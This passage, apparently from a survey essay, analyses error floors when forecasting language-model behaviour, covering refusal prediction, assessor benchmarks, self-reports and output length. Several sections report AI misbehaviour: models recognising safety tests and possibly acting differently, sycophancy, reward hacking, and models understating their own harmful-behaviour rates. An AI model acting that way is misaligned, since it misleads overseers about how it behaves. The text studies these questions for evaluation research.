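In the refusal example, a forecaster who sees only whether a request is about chemistry or history can reach an R² of at most 0.10. The forecast is still informative, since the refusal rate is 80 percent for one topic and 50 percent for the other. The R² is low because each outcome is either 0 or 1, and outcomes within a topic differ far more than the two averages do.

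Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Vision Is Not Overhead*, a study of speculative decoding, which is a way to speed up a language model. In each round, a small program called a drafter proposes the next several tokens. The main model checks them all in one pass and accepts them up to the first that differs from its own choice. Accepting more tokens per round reduces the number of passes the main model needs.

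Lee and colleagues wanted to predict the number of accepted tokens from the entropy of the main model's next-token probabilities at the start of the round. This entropy, H, is near zero when the model is almost certain of the next token, and high when many tokens are plausible. They assume that each drafted token matches the model's choice with a probability p that falls as entropy rises:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ − b₁H

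Their drafter proposes up to 15 tokens, so the expected number of accepted tokens is p + p² + … + p¹⁵. They fitted b₀ and b₁ separately for each task.

To find out how well entropy could predict accepted length, they proved the theorem about the conditional mean for this case and estimated the ceiling on R². They sorted the rounds by entropy into 50 bins and divided the variance in accepted length between bins by the total variance. This requires no formula for how accepted length depends on entropy.

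| Task | Ceiling on R² from entropy alone | R² of the fitted law | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing photographs | 0.110 | 0.097 | 89% |
| Questions about text in photographs | 0.144 | 0.091 | 63% |
| Questions about documents | 0.188 | 0.074 | 39% |

The three R² values are all low and fairly close together, but the ways to improve the predictions differ. For photographs, the law is already near the limit, so a substantially better prediction would need observables other than entropy. For documents, a better formula could more than double the R² using entropy alone. Lee and colleagues found that the formula misses the effect of copying. A model that answers questions about a document often copies text word for word, and the drafter can predict long stretches of it. In the tenth of document rounds with the lowest entropy, the model accepted 5.23 tokens on average, but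 the fitted law cannot predict more than 3.41. A version with a separate copying state reproduces the higher average.

The ceilings are low because accepted length varies widely at any given entropy. If the drafter could propose any number of tokens and the expected number accepted were μ, the variance under the law would be μ(1 + μ), so the standard deviation would exceed the mean.

The binning method can also make the ceilings somewhat too high, because it counts chance differences between the bin averages as an effect of entropy. The document task had 1,218 rounds, or about 24 per bin. If the published estimates don't already correct for this noise, the standard correction would lower the ceiling for documents from 0.188 to about 0.154 and raise the law's share of it to 48 percent. For photographs, with 4,026 rounds, the law's share would rise to about 98 percent. The conclusions about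 the two tasks would stay the same.

The remaining variance comes from differences between texts that have the same entropy. None of it comes from random sampling, because the main model always chose its most probable token. Someone with the full text and both programs could compute the accepted length almost exactly, so the ceilings apply only to predictions from entropy.

Entropy tracks averages much more closely. When Lee and colleagues divided each task's rounds into ten groups by entropy, a smooth or stepped curve that never rose with entropy explained at least 96 percent of the variance in the group averages.

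### Predicting a rate instead of a single run

The most important way to lower the floor is to predict an average over many runs. If the target is the average of m independent runs of the same prompt, its conditional variance is the single-run variance divided by m. In the refusal example, the floor falls from 0.165 for one run to 0.00165 for the share of refusals in 100 runs. The best forecaster's typical error, which is the square root of the floor, falls from about 41 percentage points to about 4.

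The excess error stays the same however many runs we average, because averaging doesn't change the difference between the forecast and the true probability. The last column of the table gives the error of a forecaster who predicts 0.8 and 0.5 when the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4.

| Runs of each prompt in the average | Floor | Ceiling on R² | Error of the 0.8 and 0.5 forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
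| 1 | 0.165 | 0.27 | 0.175 |
| 10 | 0.0165 | 0.79 | 0.0265 |
| 100 | 0.00165 | 0.97 | 0.01165 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

This forecaster's error is 6 percent above the floor when it predicts a single run, but about seven times the floor when it predicts an average of 100 runs. Averages are therefore a good way to compare forecasters, even those that will be used to predict single runs.

Repeating a prompt averages out only the randomness between its runs. If a forecaster does not know which prompt someone will run 100 times, the between-prompt variance of 0.0625 remains and the floor is about 0.064. If each of the 100 runs uses a new, randomly drawn prompt, the differences between prompts also average out. The floor is then 0.2275/100, or about 0.0023, even for a forecaster who sees none of the prompts.

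Many decisions depend on a rate. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often it will refuse ordinary requests, and a company that passes refused requests to its staff needs to know how many to expect. The randomness of any one reply hardly matters to either, but it does matter when there is only one run, such as when an agent is about to delete a database or a patient is about to act on one piece of medical advice. An accurate probability is still useful in these cases. If a failure would be 20 times as bad as stopping the agent, we should stop it whenever the chance of failure exceeds 5 percent. But some of the actions we allow will fail, and no forecaster with the same observables can predict which.

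### When the runs are correlated

Dividing the floor by m is correct only if the runs are independent given what the forecaster sees. If every pair of runs has a correlation of ρ, and v is the variance of a single run, the variance of the average is

v × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

As m grows, this approaches ρv instead of zero.

Averaging over runs does not reduce the variance that comes from a hidden setting all the runs share. In the refusal example, the model refuses borderline requests with probability 0.7 under one system prompt and 0.1 under another. Suppose all 100 runs use the same system prompt, but the forecaster does not know which one. The floor for a single run is 0.165. Of this, 0.12 would remain even if the forecaster knew the system prompt, and averaging reduces that part to 0.0012. The other 0.045 comes from the system prompt, and averaging leaves it unchanged. The floor for the average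 is therefore 0.0462, which is 28 times the figure for independent runs.

The same problem affects forecasts of test scores. Wang notes that sampling seeds act separately on each question, so their effects largely cancel in the average score. The training seed, however, affects all of a model's answers at once. A forecast made before the model is trained therefore has a higher error floor than one made afterwards, and adding questions to the test does not necessarily close the gap.

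### Why a forecaster can seem to beat the floor

A held-out error below the estimated floor means something is wrong with the comparison. One possibility is that the forecaster had information outside X. In the refusal example, if it had memorised the outcomes of one test case in ten and its error on the rest equalled the floor of 0.165, its overall error would be 0.9 × 0.165, or about 0.149. Tests on past events carry the same risk, because the outcomes may be in a language model's training data.

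The target may also have changed. Researchers sometimes run a prompt several times and keep the most common label, which is easier to predict than the label of one run. For a majority of five runs, the refusal probabilities become 0.99 for flagrant requests and 0.32 for borderline ones, and the floor drops from 0.165 to 0.113. A forecaster with an error of 0.12 on the majority label would seem to beat the single-run floor, but its error would still be above the majority-label floor.

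A different mix of prompts has a similar effect. If nine requests in ten are flagrant, the floor is 0.105, so an error of 0.12 is again unremarkable. To rule this out, we should estimate the floor on the same prompts we use to test the forecaster.

The estimates of the forecaster's error and the floor both contain sampling error. Zhou and colleagues' interval for GPT-4.1's floor ran from 0.033 to 0.077, so an error of 0.045, below their central estimate, would not be surprising. The product formula measures the excess directly, so we can get an interval for the excess by resampling whole prompts and recomputing the average product each time. A forecaster seems to beat the floor only if the whole interval lies below zero.

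Testing many forecasters makes lucky results more likely. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about world events, with the market price each received as an input. If all 527 were exactly as good as the price, a test with a 5 percent error rate would wrongly declare about 26 better. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had beaten the price.

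### Why stalled forecasters do not reveal a floor

Even when many forecasters reach about the same accuracy and stop improving, their error is only an upper limit on the floor. They may all lack the same training data or be making the same mistake.

In a current debate about forecasting world events, Daniel Reeves argues that the best human forecasters may already be close to the lower limit on error. He co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets had a typical error only 3 percent lower than that of simple statistical models for sports and 6 percent lower for film revenues. If much better methods were possible, one might expect the markets to have outperformed the models by more.

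Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* disagrees, giving odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. It argues that leagues deliberately make sport hard to predict, for example with salary caps that keep teams evenly matched. Always predicting 50 percent gives a squared error of 0.25. In the sports data, the markets' error was 0.04 lower, or about 0.21. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, professional forecasters' error was 0.13 lower, or about 0.12, on questions mostly about geopolitics. The limit for sport therefore does not carry over to geopolitics.

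The 2010 study already addressed part of this objection by looking separately at games between winning and losing teams. The markets' advantage over a model based on past wins was still small, with a typical error of 13.0 points against the model's 13.5. This is good evidence that the markets added little to past results, but it does not rule out that other information could add more.

Forecasters have also surpassed earlier plateaus that could have been mistaken for limits. Astral Codex Ten suggests that in 2010 the performance of professional "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, would have looked close to the maximum. A team called Samotsvety has since consistently done better, although the evidence for the size of its lead is partly self-reported.

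AI systems have now reached roughly the level of the best people:

- Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the leading systems and the superforecasters were too close to separate. It adds that AI may still go beyond the human level.
- Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20.03 points.
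- Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions.

Parity between AI and human forecasters could mean that both have reached the floor, or that AI is passing the human level and still improving. The results of the next year or two will therefore be more informative than parity itself. The human level is also in dispute. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the ForecastBench comparison uses human forecasts from July 2024, made by people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions. Systems that receive a market price can also come close to the market's accuracy simply by copying that price.

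Forecasts of people's lives raise the same difficulty. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes, including a child's school grades at age 15. The teams had 12,942 features of each child's life up to age nine, but the best R² for grades was only 0.19.

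This does not establish that the ceiling is near 0.19. Lundberg and colleagues point out that the teams had only 2,121 children to learn from. Even if an expert cut the features to 1,000 and allowed only for their separate and pairwise effects, a forecaster would have 500,500 numbers to estimate. All 160 teams had this same shortage of data, so all their scores could be well below the ceiling.

The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to look for causes. One girl's father died after the last of the features had been collected, and her grades suffered. No forecaster with those features could have known about the death, so its effect is part of the floor. Another girl described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the most negative answer available, but the two fought physically. The coarse question hid a difference that a better survey could have recorded. These cases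 show that the floor is above zero, but not how much of the total error it accounts for.

Nobody can rerun a childhood or an election to settle the matter. With a language model, we can rerun the prompt.

### PredictaBoard and the missing second run

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for forecasters, called "assessors", that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. An assessor gives a probability of success for each prompt. It may use the model's internal activations as the model processes the prompt, but not the model's output.

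The benchmark contains results for 41 models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For 38 of the models, it also includes results on 5,761 questions from a different test, to test how well an assessor predicts performance on unfamiliar material. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained 12 simple assessors for each model. The assessors convert the text of a question into numbers and use patterns in those numbers to predict success or failure.

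Three of the benchmark's measures judge the assessor alone:

- The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. It depends on how often the model succeeds, so it is hard to compare between models.
- Winkler's score adjusts for this. It is 0 for an assessor that always predicts the model's average accuracy and 1 for one that predicts every outcome with certainty.
- AUROC is the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5.

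Most assessors did little better than these simple baselines, and some did worse. The best had an AUROC near 0.7 and a Winkler's score near 0.15. Results on the unfamiliar test were lower still.

Another measure evaluates the model and the assessor together. A user might accept only prompts with a predicted chance of success above some threshold, and raise the threshold until the model answers at least 90 percent of the accepted prompts correctly. The share of prompts that remains is the "predictably valid region". This measure helps someone choose a system without knowing the floor. At thresholds above 95 percent, the region shrank to almost nothing for every assessor.

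The scores can show which of two assessors is better at predicting the same model, but not how close either is to the best possible. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that a perfect assessor has a Brier score of 0, but an assessor can achieve this only if the prompt determines whether the model will succeed. In the refusal example, a forecaster who knows both probabilities exactly has a Brier score of 0.165, an AUROC of 0.77 and a Winkler's score of 0.33, which would look mediocre on a scale that runs to 1.

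PredictaBoard has only one result per prompt, so its data cannot separate the floor from the assessors' excess error. The low scores may be due entirely to that excess, or partly to unavoidable error because the models' answers vary between runs.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the less accurate models are intrinsically hard to predict. For these models, assessors given richer descriptions of the questions scored worse than those given the simplest ones, apparently because they had learned accidental patterns in the training data. But learning such patterns adds error above the floor, and it can happen whether the floor is high or low. Running each model a second time on a few hundred questions would give a first estimate of how much of the error better assessors could remove.

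## Forecasting from past behaviour and in new conditions

A forecaster can use a model's earlier runs as observables when predicting its next run. Whether this reduces the lower limit on error depends on what the forecaster already knows.

Suppose the observables X already include the full prompt, the settings and the model version, and the runs are independent. An earlier output Y₁ then says nothing more about the next output Y₂:

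E[Var(Y₂|X, Y₁)] = E[Var(Y₂|X)]

The earlier run can still reduce the excess error, because the forecaster may not know the conditional mean. Suppose a model refuses a certain prompt with probability 0.1, and a forecaster who doesn't know this predicts 0.5. The floor is 0.09 and the excess error is 0.16. Laplace's rule is to predict (k + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing k refusals in n runs. With this rule, the expected excess error falls to 0.081 after one run and 0.011 after ten.

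Earlier behaviour does lower the floor when something hidden persists from one run to the next. In the refusal example, the floor on borderline requests is 0.24 for a forecaster who cannot see which of the two system prompts is in use (refusal probability 0.7 or 0.1). Now suppose this forecaster sees one earlier reply to a borderline request under the same system prompt. If the model refused, the chance that the stricter system prompt is in use rises from 0.5 to 0.875, and the best forecast for the next run is 0.625. If it answered, the chance falls to 0.25, and the best forecast is also 0.25. The new floor is

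0.4 × 0.625 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.206

After ten earlier runs it is about 0.154, which is close to the 0.15 for someone who can read the system prompt.

### Predicting reruns from one reasoning text

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained forecasters on single runs of models that reason at length before they answer. Their "Behavior Forecaster" reads the prompt, the reasoning and the answer from one run, and predicts how likely another run is to give the same answer.

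The training data came from running the model 10 times on each prompt, at a temperature of 0.6. The prompts came from up to three datasets: mathematical word problems, factual claims to check against Wikipedia, and logic puzzles. Each run's label is the share of the other usable runs that gave the same answer. This equals (c − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of usable runs and c is the number that gave that answer, including the run itself. The forecaster starts as a copy of the model whose behaviour it predicts, with a small extra network that outputs the prediction, and training adjusts all of its weights.

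For Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, the trained forecaster's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.740 with the labels. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text without such training, reached 0.224 and 0.267. Levy and colleagues estimate that the forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation those two models used.

The target here is a property of the output distribution, so the lower limit on error in predicting a single answer does not apply. Suppose a model answers "true" to a puzzle 80 percent of the time and "false" otherwise. The target is 0.8 for a run that answered "true" and 0.2 for one that answered "false". For a fixed model and settings, the prompt and answer determine the target exactly. The only lower limit comes from estimating the target from nine other runs, which gives the estimate a standard deviation of up to 0.17.

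The reasoning text therefore cannot lower the floor for this target, but it can reduce the excess error, and the reduction was large. With a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the correlation was 0.568 for a forecaster given the reasoning, 0.348 for one given only the prompt, and 0.316 for one given the prompt and the answer. Adding the answer cannot make the best possible forecast worse, so the last two forecasters must have performed well below the best possible forecast.

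Levy and colleagues also predicted how much the answer would change if someone deleted part of the prompt. The reasoning made little difference to these predictions. In the best arrangement of the input, the correlation was 0.723 with the reasoning and 0.714 without it.

The forecasters for reruns transferred poorly to new kinds of question. Levy and colleagues trained on two datasets and tested on the third:

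| Dataset left out of training | Correlation with no further training | After further training on that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | 0.242 | 0.539 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.005 | 0.438 |
| Word problems | 0.118 | 0.193 |

Each dataset had only 75 test prompts, so these figures are imprecise, but a correlation of 0.005 leaves little doubt that the forecaster had learned patterns specific to its training questions.

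### Asking the model about itself

Giving a model a questionnaire takes much less work than running it repeatedly. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the self-reports of 11 models with their behaviour in four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of whether the model gives in to social pressure (sycophancy), a test of whether its stated confidence is honest, and a test of implicit bias. They varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and correlated each model's self-reports with its behaviour across 54 conditions.

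One questionnaire asked about the specific behaviour in the task, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 over the first three tasks, about the same as in studies of people. The other questionnaire measured the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits. Its best correlations on those tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, and none was clearly different from zero.

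Users rarely give a model a questionnaire just before a task, so separate conversations are the more realistic test. The last column of the table shows how well the behaviour itself repeated between the two set-ups.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one set-up and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
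| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The square root of the run-to-run correlation limits how well any forecast can correlate with a single run. A forecast based on the model and its settings could therefore reach a correlation of at most about 0.67 for honesty and 0.64 for the card game. The self-reports came fairly close to this limit for honesty but not for the card game, so the error there is due mostly to the self-reports and not to unstable behaviour. Implicit bias was almost perfectly consistent between runs, and the self-reports predicted it fairly well but in reverse, since models showed more bias in the conditions where they more strongly stated an intention to avoid it.

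For sycophancy, the correlation between the two set-ups was −0.96 for Qwen 235B and −0.90 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Exact repeats cannot have a negative correlation except by chance, because their covariance is the variance of the conditional mean, which cannot be negative. These set-ups were not exact repeats, since only one had the questionnaire in the conversation, and the questionnaire must have systematically changed how these two models behaved. The average correlation of −0.02 therefore shows that sycophancy without the questionnaire is hard to infer from sycophancy with it, not that sycophancy is random.

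Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more stable across conversations, but did not restore the correlation in any of the other nine.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

Even an accurate self-report may contain nothing specific to the model that gives it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine evaluations and 12 model versions. The targets were rates, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, measured separately for each school subject. They compared several ways of predicting which conditions would have the highest rates:

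| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A different model, given the same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
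| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The record of past behaviour helped, but the model used its own record less effectively than an outsider did. The best predictor did not consult the model, but it works only where models behave alike. Its correlation was 0.89 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and −0.09 for one set of tasks on following company policy.

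Blandfort and Pawar also estimated the highest correlation that noise in the measured rates would allow. The forecasts from the exact questions reached a median of 27 percent of that maximum, so noise explains only a small part of their weakness. Self-reports were also biased, with models giving rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on behaviours where a high rate is harmful.

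Other researchers have found signs of self-knowledge, mostly for narrower targets. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes the test that Binder and colleagues introduced in 2024, in which a model shows introspection if it predicts properties of its own outputs better than another model can from the same prompt. Their models passed after training on the task. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a competing explanation, that models predict similar models better in general and every model is most similar to itself.

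In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) ran a related test without special training. Models had to predict, for example, a specified word among the first ten words of their own reply, without writing out any reasoning first. On average over four tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Scores on the word task ranged from 38 to 60 percent. Since the word may vary between runs, these scores may be closer to the limit on accuracy than they look.

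The two sets of results are compatible. Blandfort and Pawar conjecture that a model processing a prompt already represents something about its reply, whereas no single computation represents how often the model behaves a certain way across many prompts. This conjecture fits the pattern so far.

### Predicting some answers from others

A model's answers to one question can help predict its answers to related ones. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and guessing the results of social science experiments. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision for others, such as whether to test the patient.

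They assume that a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. The probability P of a "yes" to a given decision question then follows

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β ln(z/(1 − z))

where α and β are fitted for each question and β is positive. An observer infers z from some of the answers and uses it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, this explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the answers it had not seen. The forecasts held up fairly well on new wordings of the decision and new subject areas, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.8. Weaker models were much harder to predict.

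In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the answers together. This probability is the model's estimate about a case, such as a patient's risk, rather than a report of its own habits, so the result need not conflict with the poor results for self-reports.

Smolin and Wilder also measured how much of the variance in a model's stated probability comes from the reasoning in a particular run. They had two models write five reasoning texts for each of 30 cases, then sampled several stated probabilities after each text. About half of the variance within a case came from differences between the reasoning texts. The floor is therefore roughly half as high for a forecaster who reads the reasoning before the model states its probability as for one who sees only the case.

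Explanations can help too. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave forecasters a model's answer to one question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked them to predict its answer about a slightly different patient. The forecasters did this with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. The measure of improvement is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

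Across 18 models it ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer. But 5 to 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led every forecaster to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and explained that it preferred not to intervene, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

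As in PredictaBoard, the measure treats perfect accuracy as achievable, and Mayne and colleagues ran each question only once. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 76 percent, the measure is 20 percent. But if run-to-run variation limits any forecaster to 90 percent accuracy, the same explanation has closed 30 percent of the gap that a forecaster could close.

### When conditions change

When the joint distribution of observables and target changes, the old floor no longer applies, and a forecaster who learned from the old distribution has an expected error of

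new floor + E[(new conditional mean − old forecast)²]

where both terms are averages over the new mix of cases. The second term can grow even if the floor does not move. Suppose a model always refuses a certain kind of request, and an update makes it always answer. The floor is zero before and after, but anyone who still predicts refusal has a squared error of 1 every time. In a less extreme case, the refusal probability for borderline requests goes from 0.4 to 0.6. The conditional variance is 0.24 either way, and the old forecast of 0.4 now has an excess error of 0.04 on those requests.

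A change of users can also increase a forecaster's error, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a forecaster gives the correct probability for flagrant requests but gives 0.7 instead of 0.4 for borderline ones, an excess error of 0.09. If one request in ten is borderline, the overall excess is 0.009. If new users raise that share to nine in ten, the overall excess rises to 0.081.

Low variance in the old conditions does not guarantee accurate forecasts in new ones. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to four models and two agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model plan and use tools. In neutral conditions, the scores barely changed over five repetitions. The researchers then told the models that they were in a place such as a bar or an office, or had just been through an event such as a divorce. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score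 typically fell by about 2 points when the place changed, but it fell by nearly 20 points in several places when the model ran inside the AutoGen framework, on a scale that goes up to 60. Questionnaire scores may not predict behaviour, but these results show that adding a framework can change how a model responds to its surroundings.

A model may recognise a safety test and behave differently in it than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the resulting error can go in either direction. A model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. A forecaster who has only test results cannot tell how large the difference is, however many tests there are.

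The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found that 24 of 37 open models could tell tests from ordinary use better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They warn that test results can overstate how safely a model behaves in deployment. But a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 percent between the two settings. It also cites a study in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same as usual.

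Developers can look for warning signs. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers counted how often the model said it was in a test, both in their safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except on a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). This is mildly reassuring, but the report notes that a model can recognise a test without saying so. A better check is to keep comparing forecasts with a sample of real outcomes after release, since the excess error can rise at any time.

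### What behaviour cannot reveal about new environments

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer could infer about an agent in a new environment after watching it without limit in an old one. Their assumptions favour the observer. The agent always makes the decision that its internal model of cause and effect predicts will have the best outcome. The agent is also "grounded", meaning this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the old environment. The observer also knows those effects and which outcome the agent wants.

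The observer does not know the agent's internal model, because many models fit the same data. An agent is weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision under every internal model that fits. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. A blood-pressure marker equals 1 for 40 percent of patients and 0 for the rest. Among patients whose marker is 1, A works for all and B works for half. The hospital then starts treating patients who also take a second drug, which always sets the marker to 1. The task is to predict which treatment the AI will choose for these patients.

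The data show what happens to the 40 percent whose marker was already 1, but not how the other 60 percent would respond if a drug changed their marker. The AI could expect A to fail for all of that 60 percent or to work for all of them, so its expected success rate for A could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. For B, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. Because the ranges overlap, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit the data equally well. In one, the success rates are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and in the other, 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B.

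Their first theorem makes this exact. For an outcome Y that is 0 or 1, and a change that sets a variable to the value z, the observer can rule out decision d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z, Y=1) > P_d*(z, Y=1) + 1 − P_d*(z)

Here P_d is the probability in the old environment under decision d. The left side is the lowest success rate the agent could expect from d, and the right side is the highest it could expect from d*. The full theorem also allows for what the agent knows about each case. The more common the new condition was in the old environment, the narrower the ranges are. If the marker had been 1 for more than two thirds of patients, with the same success rates, the observer could have ruled out B, and since there are only two treatments, the AI would have been strongly predictable.

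The other theorems cover different kinds of change and different questions:

- Watching the agent in several environments narrows the ranges.
- If the agent learns that something in the environment has changed, but nobody specifies how, the observer can rule out nothing, whatever the earlier data were.
- Information about the mix of cases in the new environment can make some decisions predictable again, but does not always do so. It is not enough for the medical AI when the marker is 1 for 90 percent of the new patients.
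- Behaviour cannot reveal whether the agent believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that the outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. It does limit how much harm the agent can believe it is causing.

Weaker assumptions usually make prediction harder. In the original example, the AI could believe that A is worse than B by at most 0.4. If its beliefs about the old environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, this maximum rises to 0.55. If it pursues its own idea of health, which counts a healthy patient as healthy at least 90 percent of the time, the maximum can be as high as 0.64. Knowledge of the causal structure, by contrast, narrows the range.

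This limit is separate from the minimum error set by the conditional variance. The medical AI makes the same choice every time, so the conditional variance of its choice is zero. An observer who has watched it treat a million patients may still predict the wrong treatment for every new one. Both limits would apply to a language model that samples its outputs.

The theorems describe the worst case, in which every internal model that fits the data is treated as possible, however odd. A forecaster may have good reason to think some of them more likely, for instance because similar models have reacted to similar changes in the same way. Such a forecaster can do well on average but has no guarantee. It is also unclear how closely language models meet the theorems' assumptions, since these models do not reliably choose the best action by any fixed standard. A developer who can simulate the new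 conditions can run the model in them instead of forecasting, so the result matters most for conditions that no test can reproduce.

### Forecasts that change the behaviour

The theorem assumes that the forecast has no effect on the target. This assumption fails if the model sees the forecast or is trained on it. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour, to improve their self-predictions. The training also changed that behaviour, so the self-predictions partly described how the models had behaved before training. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it. These researchers recommend asking about a behaviour in one conversation and measuring it in another.

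If a forecast g changes the refusal probability to p(g), the expected squared error is

p(g)(1 − p(g)) + (p(g) − g)²

The first term now depends on the forecast, so it is no longer a fixed lower limit. A forecast g is accurate only if it equals the resulting refusal probability, p(g). Suppose the model sees the forecast in the conversation and tends to follow it, with p(g) = 0.2 + 0.6g. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecast of 0 is inaccurate because it results in a refusal probability of 0.2, but its expected squared error is only 0.2. A forecaster rewarded for low squared error would therefore do better by steering the model than by describing it accurately. Keeping the forecast out of the model's input and training data removes this incentive.

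## Quantities with long tails: the case of output length

Computing costs and waiting times depend on the number of tokens in a reply, but squared error is a poor way to score forecasts of it. Suppose a prompt gets a 200-token reply 99% of the time and an 8,000-token reply 1% of the time. The best forecast under squared error is the mean, 278 tokens. The lowest possible expected squared error is the variance, about 602,000, which would be zero without the rare long reply.

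Repeated runs also measure such a floor poorly. With ten runs of this prompt, the estimated variance is right on average, but any single estimate is badly wrong. The runs have a 90 percent chance of including no long reply, which gives an estimate of zero. If they include one, the estimate is about 6.1 million, ten times too high.

### Why the length varies for a fixed prompt

The probability of drawing the token that ends a reply depends on the text so far. A reply that begins with "Yes." may stop after a sentence, while one that begins with a numbered list has several items to complete. Tokens drawn later in the reply also affect its length. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, fitted a linear formula that estimates the number of remaining tokens from a model's internal activations. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", which often begins a correction, the estimate rose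 by an average of 73 tokens over 55 cases, whereas it fell by about one at comparable positions. The comparison did not control for the word, so the formula may be responding to "Wait" itself rather than to a change in what the model will do.

Records of ordinary use mix many different requests, so they cannot show how much output length varies for a single prompt. For example, *TraceLab* (2026) found that the coding agent Claude produced a median of 252 output tokens per step, with a 90th percentile below 1,700, but each step had its own input.

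Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, took 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and had Llama 3 8B answer each one 100 times. The coefficient of variation of the answer lengths for a prompt, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean, averaged 1.09. The 90th percentile was on average 4.62 times the median, and the 99th percentile was 10.77 times the median. If the model had the same small probability of stopping at every token, the coefficient of variation would be just under 1, and the two ratios would be about 3.3 and 6.6. The lengths have a longer tail than a constant stopping probability would give.

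The tail also depends on the request. The 99th percentile averaged 6.9 times the median for code and other structured output, and 16.5 times for conversation and role-play. *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes similar behaviour as heavy-tailed, but its examples are much milder. For six prompts about mathematics, coding and long documents, the longest of 100 replies was 2 to 4 times the median. If replies had the same chance of ending at every token, the longest would average about 7.5 times the median. The paper's fixed system prompt may partly explain the shorter tails, because in a separate test on coding prompts it usually shortened the replies and often made their lengths less variable.

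### How low stopping rates produce a power law

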